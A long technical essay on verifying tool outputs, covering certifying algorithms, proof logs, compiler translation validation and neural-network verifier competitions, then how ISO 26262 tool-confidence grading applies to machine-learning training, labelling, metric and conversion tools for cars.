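A claim that a check is perfect also has to state which errors it covers. A team might plausibly argue that Diff never misses a corrupted byte, because comparing file contents is simple, but even then Diff would pass a stale file. The team couldn't make the same argument for a second compiler or for a person reviewing generated code.

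## Checking an output without trusting the tool that made it

For some tasks, a tool can provide enough extra information for a small program to confirm each result completely. If that program is correct, it catches every wrong result, regardless of what went wrong inside the tool, how rare the faults are, or whether they cluster on hard cases. This is the strongest form of detection. It works well for graph software, logic solvers and some compilers, but less well so far for programs that verify neural networks.

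### Certificates

With every answer, a certifying algorithm produces an extra output, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls a *certificate* or witness. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate.

Their first example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The question is whether one can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An organiser faces this problem when dividing people between two rooms so that no two who dislike each other share a room. An ordinary program answers only "yes" or "no", so the user can't tell whether a fault has affected the answer.

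When asked whether a graph's points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins different colours, a certifying program returns the colouring with a "yes". The checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colours. For a "no", the program returns a closed route with an odd number of lines. Suppose the route goes from A to B, C, D, E and back to A. If A is red, B must be green, C red, D green and E red, but then the line from E to A joins two red points. The checker only has to confirm that the five lines exist in the graph and form a closed route.

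The program can find these certificates with little extra work. It colours one point red and spreads outwards, giving each new neighbour the opposite colour and recording which point led to it. If a line has the same colour at both ends, the program traces each end back to the starting point. The two paths are either both even or both odd in length, so together with the line they form a closed route of odd length.

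The user doesn't need to know that every graph without a two-colouring contains such a route. That theorem guarantees that a correct program can always find a certificate. If it were false, the program would sometimes have nothing to return, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer.

Certificates can also confirm that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a program assigns workers to jobs, one each, and reports that three assignments are the maximum. It can support this by listing three workers or jobs such that every possible assignment includes at least one of them. Each assignment uses up at least one of the three, so a fourth is impossible.

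McConnell and colleagues describe how a fault led the developers of LEDA, a library of graph and geometry software, to add certificates. One of LEDA's programs decides whether a graph can be drawn without any lines crossing. Version 2.0 gave the wrong answer for some graphs, although the algorithm was correct on paper. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah write in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that people used the program intensively for years before anyone discovered the error. The developers' first certifying version was much slower on large graphs, and they took some time to develop one as fast as the original.

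The checkers are much shorter than the programs they check:

| LEDA program | Lines in the program | Lines in the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest set of pairs in a graph | 280 | 26 |
| Drawing without crossings | 900 | 130 |

Certificates also make testing easier. Testers normally need inputs with known answers, but with a checker they can run the program on any input and see whether the checker accepts the result. The same check can also run every time somebody uses the program.

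McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but many problems still lack a practical one. In theory, any deterministic program can produce a weaker kind of certificate, but the construction includes a proof that the whole program is correct, and few programs have one. Certificates can also cause false alarms, because the checker will reject a correct answer if the program gets the certificate wrong.

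### Proof logs from logic solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true at once. Engineers use one, for example, to search for an input on which two circuits would behave differently. If the solver finds such an input, anyone can check it by trying it on both circuits. If the solver reports that no such input exists, the engineers need a different kind of certificate, because they can't try every input.

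The solver can keep a *proof log*, which lists new conditions that follow from the earlier ones and ends in a contradiction. Suppose a problem has four conditions:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or C
4. not A or not C

The log could contain just two entries, "A" and "contradiction". To check the first entry, the checker assumes that A is false. Condition 1 then requires B to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so A must be true. The checker adds A to the list. Condition 3 now requires C to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, which confirms the contradiction.

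A solver may need a lot of clever searching to find a useful entry, and its developers constantly change how it searches. The checker only has to follow the consequences of each entry, so it can stay the same when the solver changes. The main drawback is that the log of a long search can be enormous, and somebody has to store and check it.

### Checking every compilation

A compiler doesn't usually produce certificates, but engineers can add a separate program that compares each output with its source. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this as an alternative to proving the compiler correct. They argued that such a proof is extremely complex, and that developers have to redo it after even a minor revision, which discourages them from improving the compiler.

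Their system has two parts, an analyzer and a very simple checker. The analyzer reads the source program and the generated program and tries to prove that the second correctly implements the first. If it succeeds, it writes a detailed proof for the checker to confirm. If it fails, it produces a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. The analyzer can be complicated without putting the result at risk, because a proof is accepted only if the checker confirms it.

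They demonstrated the idea on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. Their example program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another, so it might output 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C version repeats a loop with several small steps, and its variables match those of the source program only at one point near the end of each pass. The analyzer therefore has to show that the two programs start in matching states, and that each pass of the loop from one such point to the next corresponds to a step the source program allows. Together, these prove that every run of the C program is correct, however long it lasts and whatever numbers it reads. The proof doesn't cover other runs of the compiler.

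Researchers later applied translation validation to several optimisations in the GNU C compiler, on programs as large as the Linux kernel. Proving that two programs are equivalent is impossible in general, so a validator's designers have to know roughly what kind of changes the compiler makes. If a new version of the compiler rearranges code in a way the validator wasn't designed to handle, the validator may reject a correct translation.

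CompCert, a C compiler, takes the other approach. Its developers proved most of the compiler correct once, using a proof assistant to check their reasoning, so users don't have to check that part's output each time they compile a program. The theorem is that if CompCert produces assembly code from a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the assembly code will behave in a way the C program allows. The proof doesn't cover the assembler and linker, which turn the assembly code into a finished program.

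Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers* describes the practical difference between proving a compiler correct and validating its translations. To prove a compiler correct, people need access to its internals, and they have probably written it themselves. To validate translations, they can use somebody else's compiler, but the build stops whenever validation fails, so they have to hope this is rare. A rejection the day before a release is a serious problem even if the compiler was right. The team might have to switch off an optimisation or rewrite the code that triggered the rejection.

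The two approaches also work together. In CompCert, an unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a checker that the developers have proved correct checks each decision. Proving the checker correct was easier than proving the program that makes the decisions.

### What the argument depends on

A team that relies on certificates needs four things to be true:

1. A valid certificate implies that the output has the stated property.
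2. The checker accepts only valid certificates.
3. The stated property is the one the team needs.
4. The object that passed the check is the one that goes into use.

A check can prove less than people expect. For example, confirming that a sorting program's output is in ascending order doesn't show that the output is correct, because a program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every list would pass. McConnell and colleagues point out that the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input.

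A checker may accept an invalid certificate, even when a valid one would prove the right thing. VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Entrants can show that a network violates a condition by submitting an input for which the condition fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier editions allowed a small tolerance in this check because of rounding. An input slightly outside the permitted range could therefore count as a violation, even if the network met the condition for every permitted input.

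A correct proof may also be about the wrong property. If a SIGNAL program counts down to 1 when it should stop at 0, translation validation will confirm that the C program makes the same mistake. Properties of neural networks are harder to choose. Researchers often try to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that this gives much assurance for self-driving cars. The size of the permitted change is arbitrary, they argue, and nobody can list all the future inputs around which the answer should stay the same. They also argue that the requirements for a car's perception system are hard to express as formal statements that a program could prove.

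Finally, the checked object may not be the one in use. A program that can change the checker's copy of a graph might delete a line, find a colouring of what remains and pass the check. McConnell and colleagues recommend giving the checker a private copy of the input or preventing the program from changing it. Pnueli and colleagues' validator has a similar limitation with output. It checks the generated C code, but the control system runs machine code, and a second compiler, which translates the C, could introduce errors.

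### Programs that verify neural networks

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a trained network meets a condition for every input in a stated range. For an image classifier, the condition might be that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Testing can't establish this because there are far too many possible images.

A tiny network shows how verifiers work. It has one input x between −1 and 1. Two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose. The verifier therefore splits the proof into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. A realistic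 network may require a huge number of such cases, and a mistake in one of them can lead to a false proof.

A verifier that finds a violation can return the input that causes it, called a *counterexample*, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But a verifier that reports that the condition holds usually provides no certificate. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If nobody produces one, a reported proof counts as correct.

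Most of the top two tools' answers in the 2026 competition were unchecked proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and 1,982 of its answers were proofs. Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it received no penalties. Anyone who distrusts code from a language model can confirm Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, but its 1,947 proofs depend on the code being right.

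The scoring can reward guesses. With 10 points for a right answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. If another entrant's counterexample has only a 50% chance of exposing a false proof, the threshold drops to 87.5%.

One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the condition holds if no output within the range it found would violate it. Its developer says these answers aren't sound, because the search may miss the most extreme output. Still, 204 of them counted as correct, and SobolBox got full marks on two sets of problems. On a third set, two penalties left it with a negative score.

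Disagreements don't always reveal which verifier is wrong either. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set based on vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other entrant found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the competition's vision-transformer set. The next best verifier reported 123, and nobody found a counterexample. The competition provides no stronger evidence for ACT's extra 77 proofs than it first did for Marabou's, though ACT may be better at these problems, and it compares its calculated bounds with sample runs to look for errors.

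### Planted counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing answers by planting violations. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and right answers nearby. They then searched for the planted inputs with strong methods and kept only the 206 those searches missed. A verifier that reports a proof that no violation exists in one of these cases must be wrong. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every problem contained a violation.

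The test exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, both reported proofs of all ten false conditions for two networks that used average pooling, which replaces small blocks of values with their average. Both verifiers used the same software library for their calculations. It was written on the assumption that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. This was a common-cause failure, so comparing the two verifiers would have made the false proofs look more credible. The library's developers fixed the fault after seeing the test cases.

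The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition gave false proofs for 29 planted violations. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with the same external solver, but didn't know the exact cause.

Planted violations are good at exposing faults, but a verifier that passes may still have faults that these networks don't trigger. The problems also have to stay hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set in which every condition was false, and the published description said so. A developer could have avoided penalties for false proofs by never reporting a proof on that set.

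The 2026 set was mixed again, with 60 problems. Five verifiers each received credit for 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the 2025 set, also found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. These penalties aren't necessarily for false proofs, since the competition also penalises missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new verifier, had 955 incorrect results across the main track. Its developer blamed a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which the competition's counterexample check caught.

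If a verifier finds a planted violation in a quick search before it attempts a proof, the problem no longer tests the proof procedure. The verifiers of the time missed most of the violations in Zhou and colleagues' original set, but α,β-CROWN now finds far more in the competition's set. Testers will therefore need to keep planting new ones.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the result equals the input, so for every input from 1 to 3 the result is at least 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the sum rounds back to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. A valid proof about the exact calculation would therefore have a conclusion that is false for the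 program on every input in that range.

Real networks rarely behave this badly, but a small difference can matter when an output is close to a limit, as it is for many planted counterexamples. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from the nearest correctly classified input, where inputs range from −1 to 1.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Unless it always rounds bounds in the safe direction, it may conclude that an output stays just below a limit when the output goes just above it. McConnell and colleagues report that rounding caused popular optimisation software to give wrong answers to some problems. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it handles rounding safely on ordinary processors.

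The 2026 competition tightened its rules on rounding. A counterexample now has to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs with a fixed version of a standard program. If an output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the entrant gets full points, but other entrants don't lose points for reporting a proof. Two verifiers can therefore give opposite answers in a borderline case and both score points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes decisions repeatable but doesn't give a definition of "valid" that holds for every way of running the network.

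Verifiers can also disagree because they have read the problem differently. The competition's original file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed subtly in what they accepted. The new format has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. This should remove many of the differences, although a fault in a widely used reader would now affect several verifiers at once.

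### Proofs that a separate checker can confirm

A verifier could solve the certificate problem by writing out its reasoning as a proof. For the two-unit network, the proof would list the two cases and the inequalities that settle each one. A checker would confirm that the cases cover every x from −1 to 1 and then add up the inequalities. The check wouldn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, and the checker could use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

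Some verifiers already produce such proofs. Zhou and colleagues note that each method of producing them works only with a particular verifier, so it can't show whether the many others are sound. The proofs may also be very long, since a difficult problem can involve very many cases. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from entrants as a longer-term goal. Until then, trust in most of the competition's reported proofs depends on the verifier's code, the penalty system and other entrants' attempts to find counterexamples.

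A checked proof would still usually assume exact arithmetic. The team would have to show separately that rounding in the deployed network can't change the result, or use a verifier and a checker that both account for rounding. They would also have to confirm that the car runs the same network the proof covers. Compressing the network after verification, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, produces a different network that needs a new proof.

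### Moving trust to the checker

A team with a complete check has to trust the checker instead of the tool. This is a clear gain when the checker is much simpler than the tool. Somebody can read LEDA's 26-line checker in a few minutes and has a realistic chance of noticing a mistake. McConnell and colleagues insist that users should also find it easy to understand why a certificate proves the answer. If only a specialist can follow that argument, everyone else is still relying on a program they can't judge.

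A small checker is also usually easier to prove correct than the program whose output it checks. Its developers can write it in a slower language that suits formal proofs, since checking an answer usually takes less computing than finding it. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* reports correctness proofs for checkers, along with a largely finished proof of a complicated matching algorithm. Proving the whole program correct makes the checker less important.

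The work put into one checker for proof logs can also benefit several rival solvers and all their future versions. But a fault in a shared checker can let through errors from every tool that depends on it.

Even a short checker depends on a working compiler, basic data structures and a computer that runs it correctly. Compiling a checker with the compiler it's supposed to check also risks a common-cause failure.

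Checking an output helps much less when the checker is as complicated as the tool, as a second compiler would be. Pnueli and colleagues avoided this problem by having the analyzer do the difficult work and produce a proof that a very simple program could check. Without that proof check, a validator is another large program that the team has to trust.

Under ISO 26262, a complete check gives a team a good argument for TD1 if it covers all the potential errors in that use of the tool. But if engineers can override a rejection because a deadline is close, the check's reliability depends on their judgement.

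A team should also test that the checker rejects bad certificates, because a checker that accepts everything will seem to work as long as the tool does. Testers can easily make bad certificates for the two-colouring checker by changing the colour of one point that has a line to another, or by submitting a closed route with an even number of lines. They should also submit a closed route with an odd number of lines that includes a line missing from the graph, because a checker that only counts lines would accept it.

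## Testing a trained model in place of trusting its training tools

A short program can check a two-colouring because people can define one exactly. Salay and Czarnecki point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like as exactly. Instead, people label thousands of example images, and a *training framework* such as PyTorch or TensorFlow adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers mostly match the labels. A fault in the framework could put bad weights into a car, and nobody would notice by reading millions of numbers.

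Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of ISO 26262's methods for checking software still apply when people can't interpret the program. When the methods are weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, about a quarter of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, remain usable, compared with 97% of the testing methods. These figures assume a specification exists. Without one, about half the testing methods become unusable, even if people can interpret the program. Most of the safety argument therefore rests on tests of the finished model, and engineers disagree about whether those tests can also make up for an unqualified training framework.

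### Three gradings of the training framework

According to Validas, training tools often need only TCL1. They have tool impact because the weights they produce go into the product, but Validas expects later tests of the model's behaviour to catch most mistakes, provided those tests are robust and independent. It recommends TCL3 for the tools that prepare the data or evaluate the model.

Guo (2022), of the chip maker Renesas, argues in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* that training tools should be rated TD3. If a code generator malfunctions, its output will quite possibly fail to compile, which gives medium confidence that somebody will notice. A badly trained network, however, still loads and runs, and Guo thinks it is almost impossible to judge whether a trained model is correct by examining it or by watching it work in an application.

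Later in the same article, Guo considers a team that uses 500 images for training and 500 for testing. Guo rates this TD3, which leads to TCL3. With far more images, Guo would accept TD1, and the team could avoid qualifying the framework. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If watching the model work can't show whether it is correct, watching it on more images won't help much. If watching can show this, the grade should depend on which errors the images would expose as well as on their number. Extra training images may also produce a better model, but only extra test images improve the chance of detecting a fault.

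In *Organization of ML-based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) warn that errors in training tools are hard to detect by other means, so a project may end up with several complex tools at TCL2 or TCL3. In their example, however, the frameworks get TCL1 because the team uses both PyTorch and TensorFlow and tests the final models extensively.

All three would accept TCL1 under some conditions, so they differ mainly over what a team has to show first. They also have a practical reason to want TCL1, because many of these tools, as Guo notes, are open source and difficult to qualify. Renesas supplies its own development tools, so it is no more neutral than Validas about which tools need qualifying.

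Radlak and colleagues also give a framework for managing model development as an example of a TCL2 tool. They say it can "achieve" TCL2 because of its well-defined development process, thousands of installations and thorough tests. These are evidence for qualifying the tool and do not affect its TCL.

### Self-verification and cross-verification

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example when a camera system can't recognise a sign in fog. The forerunner of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), has a short annex on training. The annex is for information only, as only the document's objectives are binding.

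In the annex, ISO (2019) describes a process that starts with data from test tracks, simulations and ordinary roads. People annotate the data, somebody checks the annotations, and a tool trains the model. The team then tests the model on the training data against criteria such as acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. ISO calls this *self-verification*. If the model fails, the team collects more data or changes the training and tries again.

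ISO warns that self-verification may not be enough, because the model may have learned a coincidence. If most of the stop signs in the training images stood in front of the same brick wall at a test track, the model might recognise the wall instead of the signs and still do well on those images. ISO's remedy is *cross-verification*, a further test on data that people have collected and annotated separately.

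Teams more often test on a *held-out split*, a share of the original images that they set aside before training. This is a better test than using the training images, but the held-out images also come from the test track and show the wall. For finding tool errors, a held-out split belongs with self-verification, since the same people and tools collected and labelled all the images. So does *cross-validation*, in which the team divides one set of data into parts and leaves each part out of training in turn. Validas lists cross-validation among the safeguards that catch training mistakes, but it isn't cross-verification, despite the similar name.

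Self-verification is still useful for checking the framework. Salay and Czarnecki say training can't count as verification because the model is "correct by construction" on its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A poor score on the training data is therefore a warning that the training itself may have gone wrong. A good score is much less informative, because a framework that works perfectly will also fit the model to bad data.

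ISO (2022) has an informative annex of guidance on "specific aspects" of its subject. The annex refers to the ISO 26262 clause on tool confidence and calls an argument based on that clause a good way to justify training tools. It adds that training can involve several steps and tools and may need additional attention, but it doesn't grade any of them. Validas says the standard describes training, self-verification and cross-verification in much the same way and refers to ISO 26262 for confidence in both the training and the verification tools.

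### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing either, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Validas says that ISO/PAS 8800, too, relies on ISO 26262 for tool confidence, and that its main contribution to tool analysis is a list of properties that data should have, such as accuracy, integrity and completeness. An analyst can use each property to identify potential tool errors. For completeness, one such error is that a tool might lose images or labels.

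Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, and the developers hold out 20% of each class of sign for internal tests. People who weren't involved in development create a further set for verification, which comes close to ISO's cross-verification. Hawkins also lists a requirement to identify differences between the development environment and the computer that will run the model, and to assess how those differences might affect safety.

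### The case for TCL1

Validas gives its reasons only briefly, but a full argument for TCL1 needs four premises:

1. Only the model's behaviour matters, so a framework error is harmless if the model still behaves acceptably.
2. The test data represents the conditions in which people will use the model.
3. The labels are right, and so is the program that calculates the score.
4. The model that passed the test is the one that goes into the car.

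If all four hold and the test is large enough, any framework error that matters should lower the score, and the team will notice.

The premise about behaviour is stronger than it may look. A compiler's output is either a correct translation or an incorrect one, but training has no single correct result. Two runs of the same framework that start from different random numbers can produce quite different weights that work equally well. If a fault slows training or leads to unusual weights, but the model still recognises signs as well as it needs to, it is hard to say what defect the fault has put into the car.

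But a model's behaviour includes more than its labels. Many models also report how confident they are, and Radlak and colleagues want software in the car to use measures of uncertainty to recognise situations the model can't handle. If a framework error makes a model overconfident without changing its labels, a test that counts correct labels will miss the error. The car might then keep driving when it should have handed control to the driver. To rely on the first premise, the team has to test every output that another part of the system uses, including the confidence scores.

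### Test images that leak into training

A model's test score is a poor guide to its performance on the road if the model was trained on some of the test images or near-copies of them. A camera records many frames of the same sign as a car approaches it. If a tool shuffles all the frames and puts a random fifth into the test set, almost every test image will have near-copies in the training set. A search for identical files won't find them, because each frame differs slightly from the next.

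Suppose a model gets 90% of new images right, but 30% of the test images have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 93% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 90%). If the requirement is 92%, a model that should fail will pass. Tests on the training data or the held-out split can't reveal the problem, since the leak makes the scores high. Cross-verification would reveal it, because the model would score about 90% on images from other roads and days. The team could also prevent the error by splitting the data by journey or by sign, so that all the frames of one sign are on the same side of the split.

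Information can leak more gradually through the choice of model. In Hawkins's example, the developers train many candidates, find those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Suppose there are 100 candidates that would each get 90% of new images right. On a test of 500 images, their scores will vary by chance, and if they vary independently, the best will score about 93%. The effect is smaller in practice because models tested on the same images tend to share some mistakes. Still, the chosen model's score is likely to be too high, and the team can correct it only with data that played no part in the choice. If the team keeps reusing the cross-verification data after each failure, that data gradually loses its value in the same way.

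Test data from a separate team can still be made with the same tool as the training data. Hawkins describes adding artificial fog, glare and rain to images, in both development and verification, where real examples are scarce. If the same program drew the fog in both sets, the model could learn to handle that program's fog and pass verification. Neither test would show how it handles real fog. The team would need at least some photographs taken in fog, or a second program that draws fog by a different method.

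### A labelling tool that corrupts both sets

Labelling is mostly manual work, and people make mistakes. Random mistakes mainly make a good model look worse than it is. A model that is right 98% of the time will score only about 95% if 3% of the test labels are wrong at random. That may cause a false alarm, but it's unlikely to let a bad model pass the test.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn them. Suppose a labelling tool exports its labels without the box around any sign that touches the edge of the picture. The model learns from thousands of examples to ignore those signs. The test set is missing the same boxes, so the scoring program doesn't record a miss when the model ignores such a sign. A model that correctly reported one would be penalised for a false detection.

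A test can therefore rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose the tool has mislabelled 3% of the test images in a consistent way. Model A has learned to reproduce these errors and is right on 98% of the other images. Model B is right on 99% of all images.

| | Share of images it gets right | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 98% |
| Model B | 99% | 96% |

Self-verification can't reveal this kind of error, because the training and test data contain the same wrong labels. Cross-verification can reveal it only if the new labels are made with a different program. In its annex, ISO asks for a database that people have annotated separately, but it doesn't mention separate tools. If a second team labels new images with the same faulty program, its labels will also lack the boxes at the edges. Labels made with a different program will include those boxes, so the model's misses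 will count as errors.

Having several people label the same images has the same weakness. In the road-marking example that Radlak and colleagues use, two people annotate each image independently, and a third annotates a random tenth of the images. This is a good way to catch individual mistakes, but all three people would lose the same boxes if they used the same faulty tool. The annotators also may not have worked separately. In another of the examples, a review finds that someone made the second set of annotations by shifting the first by a constant distance.

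Radlak and colleagues suggest measuring how far two sets of labels differ, and also averaging their coordinates. If one tool shifts every box by ten pixels, the average is still off by five, and averaging alone doesn't reveal the error. The team should compare the sets first and average them only after explaining any consistent difference.

Hawkins relies on staff training and random samples of the finished labels to check that the boxes are accurate. A sample can reveal the missing boxes only if the reviewer looks at the exported file, because the labelling program would still show every box in its place. It would be safer to have a second program read the exported labels and draw them over the images, since this checks the data that the training framework will receive.

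### A metric script and an empty class

The score comes from another program, which may be a short script that someone on the team wrote. Such scripts often go wrong when a count is zero. *Recall*, for example, is the share of the real signs of a class that the model finds. If the test set has no signs of that class, the script has to divide zero by zero, and its author may not have planned for that.

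Suppose a detector for 43 classes of sign must reach an average recall of 90%. The test set has no examples of three classes, and average recall over the other 40 is 89.5%.

| What the script does with an empty class | Reported average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 100% | 90.2% | Pass |
| Leaves it out | 89.5% | Fail |
| Counts it as 0% | 83.3% | Fail |

Leaving out the empty classes gives the correct average for the classes the team tested. But people who see only that average may not know that three kinds of sign went untested. The script should also list any class without examples and not report a pass until somebody has dealt with it.

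The problem is worse with *precision*, the share of the model's detections that are correct. If a model never reports a stop sign, its precision for stop signs is also zero divided by zero. A script that turns this into 100% will give a perfect score to a model that misses every stop sign. The model's recall would be 0%, which would reveal the failure, so the team needs to look at both.

Tests on the training data and the held-out split will normally use the faulty script, and so will cross-verification unless the second team has its own script. Even with the faulty script, cross-verification may reveal the error if the separate data happens to include the missing sign classes, because the script will then calculate their recall properly. If those signs are rare everywhere, the separate data may lack them too.

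Validas makes a good case for treating metric tools strictly, since nobody normally recalculates a score by hand. It recommends testing the calculation on small sets of known results, including empty ones. For the detector, an engineer could make up ten images and the model's answers, work out the recall on paper and compare it with the tool's result. This takes an afternoon or so, whereas qualifying a whole training framework could take far longer. Engineers could also calculate every score with two separately written scripts, though two programmers could easily make the same convenient choice about empty classes.

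### Conversion after the test

Developers usually change a model after training it and before putting it into a car. Guo describes how tools read and optimise the network, turn it into a program for the car's processor and compile it. They also usually *quantize* it, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory and time.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If nearly all the weights in part of a network lie between −0.1 and 0.1 but one is 12.7, a simple converter might spread the 256 values evenly from −12.8 to 12.7, in steps of 0.1. Almost every other weight would then become −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and most of what the model had learned there would be lost. A good converter avoids this, but a fault or a wrong setting could cause it.

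If the team ran its tests before the conversion, neither self-verification nor cross-verification could have detected the damage. Repeating the cross-verification on the converted model would probably reveal it in this example, because the score would fall sharply. Smaller changes may not affect the score. A conversion might break 2% of the answers and correct another 2% by chance, leaving the score unchanged even if the broken answers were all for signs at night.

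Back-to-back testing, which Radlak and colleagues include, would find these errors by comparing the outputs of the training model and the runtime model on the same inputs. In this case, about 4% of the answers would differ. The method needs no labels, so the team can use as many images as it can record, and wrong labels can't affect the result. It only shows whether the conversion has preserved the model's behaviour, including any errors from training.

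The comparison should run on the actual hardware, or on a simulator that the team can show is equivalent. According to Guo, some simulators match the hardware's results bit for bit but are slow, while others are faster but less accurate. Guo grades a simulator TI1 if the team uses it only for quick trials, and TI2 if its results replace some of the hardware tests, because an error in the simulator could then hide a defect.

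A correctly converted model can still receive the wrong input. If the car's software delivers the red and blue parts of each image in the opposite order from the training software, stop signs will be blue in the images the model receives. The back-to-back test won't detect this if it feeds prepared images straight into the model. Hawkins's requirements include tests of the separate components and of the integrated system, which would cover the path from the camera to the model's answer.

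The team has to repeat all this whenever the model changes. Guo expects car makers to update models frequently over the air. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it goes back into operation.

### Training with two frameworks

Radlak and colleagues base their TCL1 grade partly on using both PyTorch and TensorFlow, which have different internal architectures. In another example, they consider two road-marking detectors not diverse enough because both came from the same framework, and a fault in one commonly used layer could affect both. But they don't say what the team should compare in the TCL1 example, and the value of a second framework depends on that.

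Comparing the two sets of weights doesn't help, because even two correct runs of one framework can end with different weights. Comparing test scores is better, but scores also vary between correct runs, so a small loss of accuracy could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Training the model ten times, as Radlak and colleagues suggest to check reproducibility, would show how large the normal variation is, but it wouldn't expose a fault in the framework, because the fault would affect all ten models.

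Engineers can compare the two frameworks much more precisely by testing smaller pieces of the work. To test how each framework calculates an answer, they can load the same weights into both, give them the same image and check that the outputs agree apart from rounding. To test training, they can start both from the same weights, give them the same few images and compare how each adjusts the weights in a single step. The method works best for short runs because small rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps until the models no longer match. It also covers only the settings and layer types that the engineers try.

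Using two frameworks doesn't protect against mistakes in what they share. Both models would learn from the same corrupted labels, and the same script would probably score them. The frameworks might also call the same mathematical library on the same graphics processor. A second framework checks only the first framework's own code, so the team needs other checks for the rest of the tool chain.

### Grading the framework error by error

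The rule that a use takes the grade of its worst-covered error offers a way to settle the dispute for a particular project. A team with a large cross-verification set, a second framework and tests on the final hardware might grade some of the framework's potential errors like this:

| Potential error | Best later check | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs worse on many kinds of input | Cross-verification | TD1 |
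| One type of layer calculates wrong outputs | The same weights and images in a second framework | TD1 |
| The model is overconfident | Comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right | TD2 |
| The model fails on a rare kind of input that nobody suspects | None | TD3 |

With the last row, the framework needs TCL3. Adding ordinary test images hardly changes this, because a random set seldom includes very rare inputs. Guo's first position, TD3, is therefore the safer starting point. The offer of TD1 for more images is too generous unless the team also explains which errors those images would catch.

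A defender of TCL1 could reply that even a perfect framework would produce models with rare failures, because the training data lacked the right examples. Car makers already have to deal with those failures, perhaps with a second kind of sensor or by monitoring cars on the road, and the same measures would limit the harm from a faulty framework. This argument is reasonable if framework faults add few failures to those the car must already tolerate, which depends on what real framework faults look like. An assessor would also have to decide whether tolerating a failure in the car counts as detecting the tool's error.

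Validas's position is strongest when the team fully meets its condition that the checks be robust and independent. Most of the work lies in meeting that condition, which involves separate data, separate labelling tools, a tested metric script and a repeat of the tests after conversion. This effort is probably more useful than qualifying a large open-source framework, because the checks also catch bad data and poor choices of model. A qualified framework would produce a bad model from these just as readily as an unqualified one.

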